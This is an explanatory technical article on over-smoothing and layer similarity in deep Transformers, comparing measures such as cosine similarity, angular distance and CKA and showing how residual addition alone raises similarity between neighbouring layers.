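# Over-smoothing in deep Transformers: what similarity between layers says about added depth

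## Two kinds of similarity inside a Transformer

The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models and many image models. It is a stack of layers with the same structure but different learned weights. Small models have about a dozen layers, and some of the largest have more than a hundred. The first layer receives the input as a set of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and each layer adjusts the vectors before passing them to the next. Each extra layer makes a model slower and more expensive to run, so it matters whether every layer is useful.

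Measurements on trained Transformers give some reason for doubt, because most layers change the vectors only slightly, and in the standard design the later layers tend to change them least. Some researchers call this over-smoothing, but the term already referred to a different failure of deep networks, which involves a different comparison between vectors.

### What a layer does to a token

A Transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and small square patches in an image. It gives each token a starting vector, called the embedding, of several hundred or several thousand numbers. After each layer l, the model holds one vector per token, called the token's hidden state and written h_l. The embedding is written h_0.

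Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For a given token it computes a score against every token in view, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, write this compactly. If X is the matrix with one token per row, the weights are

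A = softmax(X W_Q W_K^T X^T / √k)

and the output is A X W_V W_proj, where the W matrices are learned and k is the number of columns in W_Q and W_K. A real layer runs several such "heads" side by side and sums their outputs. The second part, the feed-forward sublayer, treats each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. All mixing between tokens therefore happens in attention.

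Neither sublayer replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what was there before, through what engineers call a residual connection. In the form that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, give for current language models, the rule is

h_(l+1) = h_l + F(LN(h_l))

Here F is the attention or feed-forward computation, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In attention, F also takes the other tokens as input. The formula is exact for one sublayer; for a whole layer it is shorthand, with F covering everything the two sublayers add. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the last hidden state is the embedding plus every sublayer's output. This running sum is usually called the residual stream, a view popularised by *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer takes the stream as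 input and adds an update to it, h_(l+1) − h_l.

The place of the normalisation turns out to matter a good deal. There are two main versions:

Pre-LN: h_(l+1) = h_l + F(LN(h_l))

Post-LN: h_(l+1) = LN(h_l + F(h_l))

The original Transformer of 2017 used Post-LN, as did BERT, Google's 2018 language model. GPT-3 and most language models since use Pre-LN. Pre-LN normalises only the sublayer's input and leaves the old hidden state unchanged, so the stream can grow until a final normalisation just before the prediction. Post-LN normalises the sum, which rescales old and new content together at every step. Pre-LN became more common because it is easier to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traced this to better-behaved gradients at the start of training, which let engineers drop the slow learning-rate warm-up that Post-LN needs. But *SiameseNorm* (2026) argues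 that a growing stream dilutes what later layers add to it.

### Two comparisons that can disagree

Both kinds of similarity usually use the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. The cosine is 1 when the states point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. The two kinds differ in which pair of hidden states they compare.

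Token similarity compares different tokens at the same layer. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measures it by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in a sequence. When the average is near 1, the tokens' vectors point in nearly the same direction, which makes the tokens hard to tell apart. Layer similarity compares each token's vector at two layers, usually neighbours, and averages over tokens. When that average is near 1, the layer between the two measurements has hardly changed the vectors' direction.

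Nothing ties one number to the other. Take two tokens, A and B, with hidden states of only two numbers each, and follow them through one layer:

| | A before | A after | B before | B after | Token similarity | Layer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (0, 10) | (−1, 10) | 0 before and after | 0.995 for both tokens |
| Case 2 | (10, 1) | (−1, 10) | (10, −1) | (1, 10) | 0.98 before and after | 0 for both tokens |

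In the first case, the layer barely changes either token's hidden state, and the two stay at a right angle to each other. In the second, it rotates both by 90 degrees while they remain almost parallel. For token A, this rotation requires adding (−11, 9), a vector about 1.4 times as long as its original hidden state.

A similar split appears in real networks. Guan and He (2025), in *Solving Oversmoothing in GNNs via Nonlocal Message Passing*, built attention networks of up to 256 layers to classify the papers in Cora, a small citation database. They used Laplacian energy to measure how much the vectors of linked papers differ; it is zero when all the vectors are identical. In untrained Post-LN networks, the energy of the final output fell from 0.558 with 2 layers to about a trillionth with 256. After training, the deepest Post-LN network classified only 29.8% of test papers correctly, compared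 with 87.7% for the shallowest. With Pre-LN, the energy rose from 1.70 to 23.23 and accuracy at 256 layers was still 87.3%, yet neighbouring layers of the trained network had very similar hidden states.

The Pre-LN half of that result is more useful here, but Laplacian energy grows with the length of the vectors, which Pre-LN leaves free to increase. A rise in energy therefore does not prove that the angles between papers widened. The accuracy is better evidence that the network could still tell the papers apart. The low layer similarity that Guan and He plot for the Post-LN half comes from their modified Post-LN network, so it is weaker evidence about plain Post-LN.

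### How one word came to cover both

The term "over-smoothing" comes from work on graph neural networks, which classify the points of a graph using the links between them. Li, Han and Wu (2018) showed in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* that a common layer in these models replaces each point's vector with a weighted average of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. Some averaging improves accuracy. On Cora, with 20 labelled papers per class, one such layer reached 70.8% accuracy and two reached 79.8%, against 53.1% and 55.9% for networks of the same depth without averaging.

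Too much averaging is harmful. The same study passed a social network of 34 karate club members in two groups through one to five untrained layers. Two layers separated the groups fairly well, but from the third on, the points became hard to tell apart. The study also proved that, under mild conditions, repeated averaging eventually erases the initial differences between points in a connected part of the graph. The points converge to the same value or, in the variant these networks actually use, to values that depend only on how many links each point has.

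Attention is a weighted average too, taken over a whole sequence instead of a few neighbours, so the same concern soon arose for Transformers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention layers stacked without residual connections or feed-forward sublayers drive all tokens towards one vector, an extreme known as rank collapse. In image models, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, found that the average absolute cosine similarity between patches exceeded 0.7 after the last layer of a 24-layer network. They called this over-smoothing. Shi and colleagues then applied the term to BERT and used it to replace several competing names. The term is still used in this original sense. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), for example, treats over-smoothing and rank collapse as the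 same thing.

Similarity between layers soon entered the same literature. In *DeepViT*, Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied why image Transformers stopped improving as more blocks (layers) were added. In a 32-block model, they found that after the 17th block more than 90% of the attention patterns closely matched those of nearby blocks, and that the image features stopped evolving after the 20th. They called this problem attention collapse. They compared layers and did not claim that the patches of an image had become alike.

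Dovonon and colleagues nevertheless list it as "a similar observation" to the graph result of 2018, although all three of their definitions of oversmoothing compare tokens within a layer. Later papers have added to the confusion. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) uses the term "representation collapse" and plots the cosine similarity between the inputs of successive layers, while Wang and colleagues describe hidden states that change little from layer to layer as "progressively smoothed". A reader who sees any of these terms has to check which vectors the paper compares.

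### What "similarity rises with depth" can mean

An earlier study measured the two kinds of similarity separately. In *Shallow-to-Deep Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained English-to-German translation systems whose encoders, the part that reads the source sentence, had different numbers of layers. For each encoder, they plotted the average cosine between a token's hidden states at adjacent layers. Adjacent layers were more alike in deeper encoders. They also compared each token with the average vector of its sentence and found that tokens moved closer to that average in the higher layers. They saw this second trend as beneficial because it gives the part of the system that writes the translation easier access to the sentence as a whole.

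Translation quality still improved with depth. On BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations, the system reached 27.05 with 6 encoder layers, 28.95 with 24 and 29.44 with 48. The added parameters alone don't seem to explain the whole gain. The 48-layer system had 194 million parameters, compared with 63 million for the 6-layer one, but a system with 6 wider layers and 210 million parameters scored only 28.79. The team also made use of the similarity between layers by training a shallow encoder, copying its top layers to make a deeper one, and then continuing to train. For 48 layers, this cut training time by 35% and raised the score slightly, to 29.60.

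The finding is about encoders of different depths, but people often confuse it with the claim that similarity increases towards the later layers of a single model. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a model rotates a token's hidden state by a total of 90 degrees, in equal steps and in the same direction. With 6 layers, each step is 15 degrees and every layer similarity is 0.966. With 24 layers, each step is 3.75 degrees and every layer similarity is 0.998. The deeper model has a higher average similarity, but similarity doesn't increase from early to late layers in either model.

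The two claims also rest on different evidence. For models of different depths, it comes from the translation encoders and from Zhou and colleagues, who trained image models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 blocks and found that the share of blocks with similar attention patterns grew with the number of blocks. Attention patterns are the weights A, so this is indirect evidence about hidden states. Within a single model, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between adjacent layers in the late-middle part of language models, for example from layer 23 to layer 28.

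The rise within a model has exceptions. According to *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026), many recent open-weight language models change the hidden state very little in their middle layers and a great deal in the last one. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found the high plateau in the early layers of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Dream-7B, a diffusion model that started from the weights of an ordinary language model, had no such plateau. This suggests that the difference comes from training rather than layer design.

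### From similar layers to spare layers

High similarity between layers may mean that a model has more layers than it can use. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* labels its high-similarity layers "idle", on the grounds that a layer that barely changes the hidden state contributes little new information. If that is right, engineers could remove such layers from finished models, or build the next model with fewer, wider layers.

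The deeper encoders in the translation results had more similar layers and also translated better, which is evidence against the simplest version of this inference. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes the same combination in language models, where most layers make similarly small updates, yet the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The paper proposes that the layers act like repeated estimates whose errors partly cancel. If so, a layer can be much like its neighbours and still help reduce the loss.

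## Measuring how much each layer changes the hidden state

Calling a layer idle requires measuring how much it changed the hidden state. Researchers use about half a dozen measures, which can give different results. For example, a layer may make a token's hidden state 30% longer without changing its direction. Most published numbers are averages, and how researchers average can matter more than which measure they choose.

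### From text to a curve

The basic procedure varies little between studies, and *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* describes one version. The researchers took 4,800 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and cut each one off at 1,024 tokens. They ran a trained language model on the documents and saved each token's embedding and its hidden state after each layer. For Pythia-410m, an open research model with 24 layers, that makes 25 vectors per token. They discarded padding, the filler that brings short documents up to a common length, and computed the angle between each vector and the next. They then averaged each of the 24 angles over about two million tokens and plotted the averages against layer number.

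The learned weights in a Pre-LN model's final normalisation can change the direction of the last hidden state. Anyone who records that state after the normalisation will wrongly attribute this change to the last layer.

Other studies differ mainly in the text and in which tokens they count. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 samples of C4, another web collection, but measured only the final token of each, because a token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the final token's state depends on the whole text. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) averaged over 256,000 tokens of C4. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) took most of its measurements on 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

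The shape of the similarity curve may not depend much on the input text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares adjacent-layer similarity in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, on a second set of maths word problems and on Countdown, an arithmetic search task. Similarity is high on all three, and the curves have similar shapes. But these tasks all involve arithmetic, so the curve could look different for novels or computer code.

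### Measures of direction

Most studies start from the cosine:

cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) = (h_l · h_(l+1)) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+1)‖)

The dot in the numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. ‖h‖ is the length of h. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine, averaged over tokens, so a low score means little change.

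Gromov and colleagues instead used angular distance:

d(h_l, h_(l+1)) = arccos(cos(h_l, h_(l+1))) / π

Angular distance is easier to read than cosine similarity when layers are very similar, because the cosine is almost flat near 1. A turn of 5 degrees gives a cosine of 0.996 and a turn of 10 degrees gives 0.985, so it is hard to see that the second turn is twice as large. The angular distances are 0.028 and 0.056. Gromov and colleagues did not expect the choice of measure to matter much, and for a single token it can't change which of two layers turned the state more. But converting a published average from one measure to the other is only approximate. If half the tokens don't turn at all and the other half turn by 60 degrees, the average angle is 30 degrees, but the average cosine is 0.75, which corresponds to 41 degrees.

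All of these measures ignore length, which in some models holds information that direction lacks. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a score that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from how far its hidden states move across layers and over time. Replacing distance with cosine made the score much worse on the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, and one cosine version often did worse than chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, cosine could match or beat distance.

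The hidden states of different tokens often share a large common component, which can make a layer's changes look small. Suppose the average state over all tokens is (10, 0) both before and after a layer, and the layer takes one token from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the token's two states is 0.98. With the average subtracted, the same change is a complete reversal from (0, 1) to (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Csordás and colleagues attribute the very high similarity of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 70B to anisotropy, the crowding of hidden states around a shared direction. Block Influence and angular distance are calculated without subtracting the average, so a high similarity can partly reflect a component that all tokens share and the layers leave unchanged.

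### Measures of size, and how they relate to the cosine

The length of the update, ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖, measures how much a layer added. It is hard to interpret alone, since an update of length 30 is large next to a hidden state of length 50 and small next to one of length 1,000. Dividing by the length of the hidden state gives the relative update size, r. But r ignores the update's direction, so a layer that adds something new can have the same r as one that only lengthens the existing hidden state.

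Csordás and colleagues also computed the cosine between each layer's update and the hidden state. They interpreted a positive value as strengthening features already in the state, a negative value as erasing them, and zero as writing something new. They caution that if a layer erases one feature and writes another in the same update, the cosine doesn't reveal the new one.

Relative update size and direction together determine the layer similarity exactly. Call the old state h, the update u, and the angle between them φ. The dot product of the old and new states is

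h · (h + u) = ‖h‖² (1 + r cos φ)

and the squared length of the new state is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² (1 + 2r cos φ + r²)

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths cancels ‖h‖ and leaves

cosine = (1 + r cos φ) / √(1 + 2r cos φ + r²)

Take an update 30% as long as the state, so that r = 0.3. At a right angle, cos φ is 0 and the formula gives 1/√1.09, or 0.958. That is a turn of 16.7 degrees and an angular distance of 0.093. Other directions give other results:

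| Angle φ between update and state | Cosine of old and new state | Angular distance | New length ÷ old length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (parallel) | 1 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 60° | 0.975 | 0.071 | 1.18 |
| 90° | 0.958 | 0.093 | 1.04 |
| 120° | 0.956 | 0.094 | 0.89 |
| 180° (opposite) | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the top and bottom rows, the layer changes the hidden state's length by 30%, but the cosine stays at exactly 1. Missing such changes in length is the main weakness of direction measures in a residual network.

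The formula also implies that, for r below 1, an update can turn the state by at most arcsin r, which is 17.5 degrees for r = 0.3. A small relative update therefore guarantees a high cosine, though a large update can also produce one. Turning a state by 90 degrees takes an update at least as long as the state.

Definitions of relative size vary slightly. One version that Men and colleagues tested divides the size of the update by the size of the new state instead of the old one, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) does the same. This makes little difference when the update is at a right angle to the old state, but when the update points in the opposite direction, r = 0.3 becomes 0.43.

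### Comparing whole sets of states

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works on many examples at once. Put one example in each row of a matrix H for one layer and a matrix H′ for another, and subtract the average from each column. Then

CKA = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where the double bars now mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Roughly, it is high when examples that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other. The subtraction deals with the shared component described above, and the formula works even for layers of different widths.

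CKA can miss large changes because it equals 1 whenever one set of states is a rotated, mirrored or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. If a layer applied one rotation that turned every hidden state by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between its input and output would be 0, but their CKA would be 1. CKA also gives one number for the whole set, so it can't show whether only some tokens changed. Earlier work also found it sensitive to outliers.

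Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, tested whether the difference matters in practice. They trained DeiT-S, a small image Transformer, from scratch on the image collections CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. They compared each layer's centred features with those of the last layer, using both CKA and cosine similarity averaged over images. The two measures followed similar curves across the layers. Since only CKA ignores rotation, they concluded that the features rotate little between layers, which they attribute to the residual connections.

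Language models give similar results. In LLaDA-8B, CKA and token-by-token cosine both show that nearby layers are more alike than distant ones. Gahtan and colleagues studied models from several families and found a correlation above 0.97 between a model's average Block Influence and 1 minus its average CKA for neighbouring layers. The two measures therefore agree on which models have more similar layers, though their values can still differ.

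### Readings from trained models

The most quoted measurements come from Sun and colleagues. In DeepSeek-7B, an open-weight language model with seven billion parameters, the angular distance between neighbouring layers falls below 0.2 after layer 18. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers are less than 0.2 from the previous layer. In LLaMA2-13B, the distance approaches zero over the last third of the network.

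An angular distance of 0.2 is not especially small, though. It is a turn of 36 degrees. Converting a few published values to the same units shows how differently they can come across:

| Published value | Angle | Cosine | Angular distance | r, if the update is at a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.95, exceeded in "idle" layers | 18° | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 radians, middle layers of Pythia-410m | 26° | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
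| Angular distance of 0.2, upper limit for later layers of DeepSeek-7B | 36° | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The top row shows the level that *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* reports for its idle layers. A layer just above that level could still add an update almost a third as long as the hidden state, so "idle" is an odd label for it.

The values from Sun and colleagues may also not be raw distances. For a small model with a modified normalisation, they report that most layers are more than 0.6 from their neighbours. If these are raw distances, the state turns by more than 108 degrees at most layers, which would require each of those updates to be longer than the state and to point largely against it. According to the caption of a related plot, the distances were "scaled to the range [0, 1]". If the figures for the larger models were scaled in the same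 way, the downward trend still holds, but 0.2 can't be converted to an angle.

The Pythia-410m readings don't have this problem. Most middle layers turn a token's state by a fairly even angle of about 0.45 radians (26 degrees), while the first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees. It is unclear from the description whether the last state was recorded before or after the final normalisation, so some of the last layer's turn may come from the normalisation. The same pattern appears in other Pythia sizes and in Qwen-2.5. In OPT, an older family from Meta, the last layer doesn't turn the state by a large angle on average.

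Csordás and colleagues measured the lengths of the hidden state and of the attention and feed-forward outputs added to it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the hidden state grows quickly with depth, while the outputs grow more slowly. Relative to the hidden state, the outputs stay fairly steady in length through the first half of the network, drop sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rise again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions show much the same pattern.

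The direction of the updates changes at about the same point. After the earliest layers, most updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B point partly against the hidden state. From the middle on, most point partly along it. This change alone increases the similarity between layers. By the formula above, with r fixed at 0.3, moving φ from 120 to 60 degrees raises the cosine from 0.956 to 0.975. So the later layers of this model are probably even more similar than their smaller updates alone would make them.

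Gahtan and colleagues found that the average relative update size across each model was 0.54 for the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 0.37 for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 for the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. The average CKA between neighbouring layers was 0.856, 0.964 and 0.973, respectively. These come from states averaged over each passage, so they are only loosely comparable with the per-token measurements.

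### Where similarity doesn't rise steadily

Similarity rises with depth in some of these curves but follows a different pattern in others. In Pythia-410m, similarity jumps after the first layer, stays roughly level, and drops sharply at the end. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative update size falls abruptly rather than gradually. Gromov and colleagues found that the most similar layers were deep in the network in most of the seven models they measured, but that any stretch including the last layer had close to the lowest similarity for its length. They also found odd "islands" of high similarity among the early layers of the first-generation Qwen models.

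Csordás and colleagues found that the contributions of later layers decline less in the Qwen 3 series than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. In the 32B model, the later layers even contribute more than the early ones.

The placement of normalisation can also reverse the trend. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in this placement. Angular distance shrank gradually with depth in the Pre-LN model, while in the Post-LN model the early layers were similar and the later layers grew more distinct. Men and colleagues tracked the similarity between each layer's input and output during training and found it higher with Pre-LN. However, their Post-LN model became unstable after about 26 billion tokens, so the comparison covers only part of a normal training run.

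The training data can also affect how similar the layers are. In the DeiT-S model that Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the higher layers were very similar to each other. The same design trained on ImageNet kept changing its features all the way through. The more likely explanation is that CIFAR-10 was too easy to need all the layers, though an engineer who looked only at the first model might have concluded that the design had too many.

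### First tokens and averaging

In many language models, the hidden state of a text's first token develops a very large norm. Gahtan and colleagues found that at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, this norm is about 310 times that of other tokens' states. The ratio peaks at 203 in Mistral-7B, also at layer 2, but at only 1.5 in OLMo-2-7B.

The effect of an oversized token depends on the order of the calculation. Men and colleagues compute a cosine for each token and then average, so an oversized token counts no more than any other. In Pythia-410m, the hidden states of about 0.4% of tokens stop changing direction early and barely change through the middle layers. Those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. They have little effect on an average over long documents, but in a 20-token prompt the first token would have a weight of 5%.

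Gahtan and colleagues compare layers using mean-pooling, which averages the hidden states of a whole passage into one vector. Long vectors dominate this average. Suppose a passage has 512 tokens, the first with a state of length 310 and the rest with states of length 1 in unrelated directions. The 511 ordinary states add up to a vector of length about 23, so the average points within about 4 degrees of the first token's state. The measurement then mostly describes the first token, which in many models is just a fixed marker for the start of the text.

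A two-token example shows how much the methods' results can differ. A layer leaves token A's state unchanged at (300, 0) and rotates token B's state by 90 degrees, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

| Method | Layer similarity |
|---|---|
| Cosine for each token, then average | 0.50 |
| Rescale each state to length 1, pool, then cosine | 0.71 |
| Pool the raw states, then cosine | 1.00 |

Gahtan and colleagues checked their results for this effect. They estimated how many effectively distinct hidden states each model passes through, and compared that with the number that adding unrelated updates would give. A lower estimate means that the layers are more alike. With plain pooling, Llama-3.1-8B came out 24% below the baseline. When they rescaled every token's vector to the same length before pooling, it came out 41% below. Gemma-3-12b went from 17% above the baseline to 34% below it, while OLMo-2-7B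 stayed at 41% below. The artefact had therefore made the layers of Llama and Gemma look less alike than they are. Gemma's estimate changed the most even though its first token's vector is never more than 11 times as long as the others, so the size of the spike is a poor guide to the size of the error.

Using a single token isn't a safe alternative to the pooled average. Switching to the second token alone moved Qwen3.5-9B from 41% below the baseline to 16% below.

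Pooling can also cancel out changes to individual tokens. If a layer adds (0, 1) to one token and (0, −1) to another, the pooled state doesn't change. Rescaling the states doesn't fix this, so they have to be compared token by token.

### Next layer, nth layer or last layer

Many plots of layer similarity compare hidden states more than one layer apart. Gromov and colleagues wanted to find whole blocks of layers to remove, so they measured the angular distance between the input of layer l and the input of layer l + n. For Llama-2-70B, n runs from 1 to 64, and only the curve for n = 1 shows how much each layer changes the hidden state.

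The distances across single layers don't determine the distance across many layers. Suppose each of nine layers turns the state by 10 degrees, an angular distance of 0.056 per layer. If all nine turn it in the same direction, the total is 90 degrees, or 0.5. If each turns it in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, and the total is 29 degrees, or 0.16. If they turn it back and forth, the total can be close to zero. A small distance across a long block may therefore mean that the layers changed the state little, or that their changes cancelled out.

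Jiang and colleagues compare each layer with the last one. The resulting similarity curve must end at 1, because the last layer is identical to itself. The curve will usually climb towards the end whether or not the later layers make smaller changes than the early ones, so the climb is not evidence that they do.

Colours can mislead in the same way. Gromov and colleagues show their distances as heat maps with one row for each block length n, and they rescale each row to run from 0 to 1. This serves their purpose of making the most similar block of each length easy to find, but it hides how large the distances are. The brightest square in a row marks the smallest distance for that n, which may be an angle of 5 degrees in one row and 50 in another. Two models with matching colours can also have very different angles.

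## How much similarity simple addition produces

Each layer in a residual network adds its update to everything already in the stream, so even a completely new update may only slightly change the direction of a hidden state with a large norm. The cosine between neighbouring layers is therefore often high even when the layers contribute a lot, so a high cosine alone doesn't suggest that they contribute little.

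### A model in which every layer adds something new

Suppose that every update has the same length a and is at a right angle to all earlier updates. Leave the embedding out for now, so that h_l is the sum of l updates. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is l a². The next update is at a right angle to h_l and adds nothing to the dot product, so h_l · h_(l+1) is also l a². Dividing by the two lengths gives

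cosine = l a² / (√l a × √(l+1) a) = √(l/(l+1))

The length a cancels, and only the number of layers matters.

| Layers so far (l) | Relative update size | Cosine of h_l and h_(l+1) | Turn | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 45.0° | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.894 | 26.6° | 0.148 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.943 | 19.5° | 0.108 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.970 | 14.0° | 0.078 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.985 | 10.0° | 0.056 |
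| 64 | 0.13 | 0.992 | 7.1° | 0.040 |

Similarity rises with depth even though no layer repeats another's update. In a 32-layer model, each layer's update makes up 1/32 of the final hidden state's squared length. The second layer turns the state by 45 degrees and the last by 10 only because the state is longer by the last layer. Counting attention and feed-forward sublayers as separate updates gives the same similarities, since h_l then contains 2l updates and h_(l+1) contains 2l + 2, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

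This baseline passes 0.95 at l = 10. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* uses 0.95 as its threshold for "idle" layers. By that rule, even in a model where every layer adds something new, all layers from the eleventh on would count as idle.

### Untrained and trained networks

The assumptions of equal lengths and right angles describe many networks fairly well before training. The idea goes back to work on image networks, where De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showed that random starting weights make a block's output uncorrelated with its input, while normalisation holds the output's variance at about 1. The variance of the stream therefore grows by about 1 per block, and block l supplies only 1/(l+1) of the variance of the sum. That fraction equals 1 minus the square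 of the baseline cosine.

De and Smith saw this as an advantage. Without normalisation, each block's output is as large as the stream it joins, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.707 at every depth, and the stream grows exponentially. Dividing each sum by √2 stops the growth but keeps the large relative updates. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 88.9% accuracy with 100 layers and failed to train with 1,000, while batch-normalised networks reached 94.7% and 94.6% at those depths. When they removed the normalisation and instead divided each block's output by the square root of the number of blocks at the start of training, accuracy was 94.2% at both depths. So small relative updates at the start of training helped make these very deep networks trainable.

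*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* proved a similar result for Transformers. In a simplified, untrained Pre-LN model of width d, the expected squared length of the hidden state starts at d and grows by between d/2 and 3d/2 per layer. Men and colleagues used this growth to argue that similarity approaches √(L/(L+1)) at layer L. They took the high value as a sign that the layer's role "may be relatively small" and that removing it might do little harm. But the same value arises when each layer's contribution is entirely new, so it can't support that conclusion by itself.

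In some trained models, updates are nearly at right angles to the stream. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that in OPT models the cosine between a sublayer's input and its output was near 0, but the cosine between the input and the sum of the two was near 1, because the input vector was much longer than the output vector. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that updates were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers of most models and pointed increasingly along it in later layers. Phi-1 showed the reverse trend. A right angle to the stream is a weaker condition than the baseline requires, because an update can repeat one earlier update, cancel another, and still be at a right angle to their sum.

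Real layers can also turn the state more than the baseline does. The middle layers of Pythia-410m turn each token's state by about 26 degrees, compared with 16 degrees for the baseline at l = 12.

### Updates that overlap

Now let every pair of updates have a cosine of c instead of 0. The overlaps lengthen h_l and also increase its dot product with h_(l+1). The cosine becomes

√( l(1 + lc) / ((l+1)(1 + (l−1)c)) )

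| Layers so far (l) | c = −0.02 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.928 |
| 16 | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| 32 | 0.958 | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Small overlaps between updates accumulate over many layers. If every pair of updates has a cosine of 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees, the stream after 16 layers is 6.3 times as long as one update, instead of 4 times as it would be with orthogonal updates. The next update has a cosine of 0.25 with the stream. The layer similarity is then 0.989 instead of 0.970, and the turn is 8.4 degrees instead of 14.0. Slightly negative overlaps have the opposite effect and nearly flatten the curve between 16 and 32 layers. Small correlations between updates matter a good deal in a deep model, but a comparison of any two layers could easily miss them.

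### The size of the starting embedding

The embedding stays in the stream too. If it is m times as long as an update and at a right angle to all of them, the cosine is

√((m² + l)/(m² + l + 1))

This is the baseline shifted by m² layers. With m = 4, the first layer already has a similarity of 0.970, as if 16 layers had come before it. With m = 10, similarity is 0.995 at the first layer and 0.996 after 32 layers, so the curve is high and almost flat even though every update is new. A very short embedding lowers similarity at the first layer. With m = 0.1, that layer turns the state by 84 degrees, which may be why the first layer of Pythia-410m turns its state by nearly 90 degrees.

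The scale of the starting weights affects m. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the embedding with the sum of all updates in an untrained model. Normalisation removes the embedding's scale before a layer processes it, so the size of an update depends on the layer's own weights. A feed-forward sublayer multiplies its input by two weight matrices, so halving all the starting weights, including the embedding's, halves the embedding but cuts the sublayer's update to a quarter. The updates dominate the stream if the starting weights are large enough, but the embedding dominates if they are small enough.

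### An effective-depth score and its reference value

Gahtan and colleagues turned the addition baseline into a test for whole models. Their effective-depth score uses CKA, the measure that compares how a set of passages is arranged at two layers. Let ρ(k) be the average CKA between all pairs of layers that are k apart. For a model with L layers, the score is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1

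The formula is adapted from one used in statistics to estimate how many independent observations a correlated series is equivalent to. D equals L when different layers have nothing in common, because every ρ(k) is then 0, and it equals 1 when all layers are identical. D simplifies to 1 divided by the average CKA over all L² ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself.

Gahtan and colleagues calculate the CKA score for a model whose layers all add something new. They leave out the embedding and assume that the updates vary across passages by the same amount and in the same pattern, and that no update is correlated with any other. Layers i and j, with i the earlier, therefore share the first i updates. The CKA formula then gives i²/(i × j), or i/j, which is the square of the cosine √(i/j) between such states.

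The rest is a sum over pairs. For a given layer j, the values i/j for all earlier layers add up to (j − 1)/2. Adding these over all layers, doubling to count both orders, and including L ones for the self-pairings gives L(L + 1)/2. Dividing L² by this total gives

D = 2L/(L + 1)

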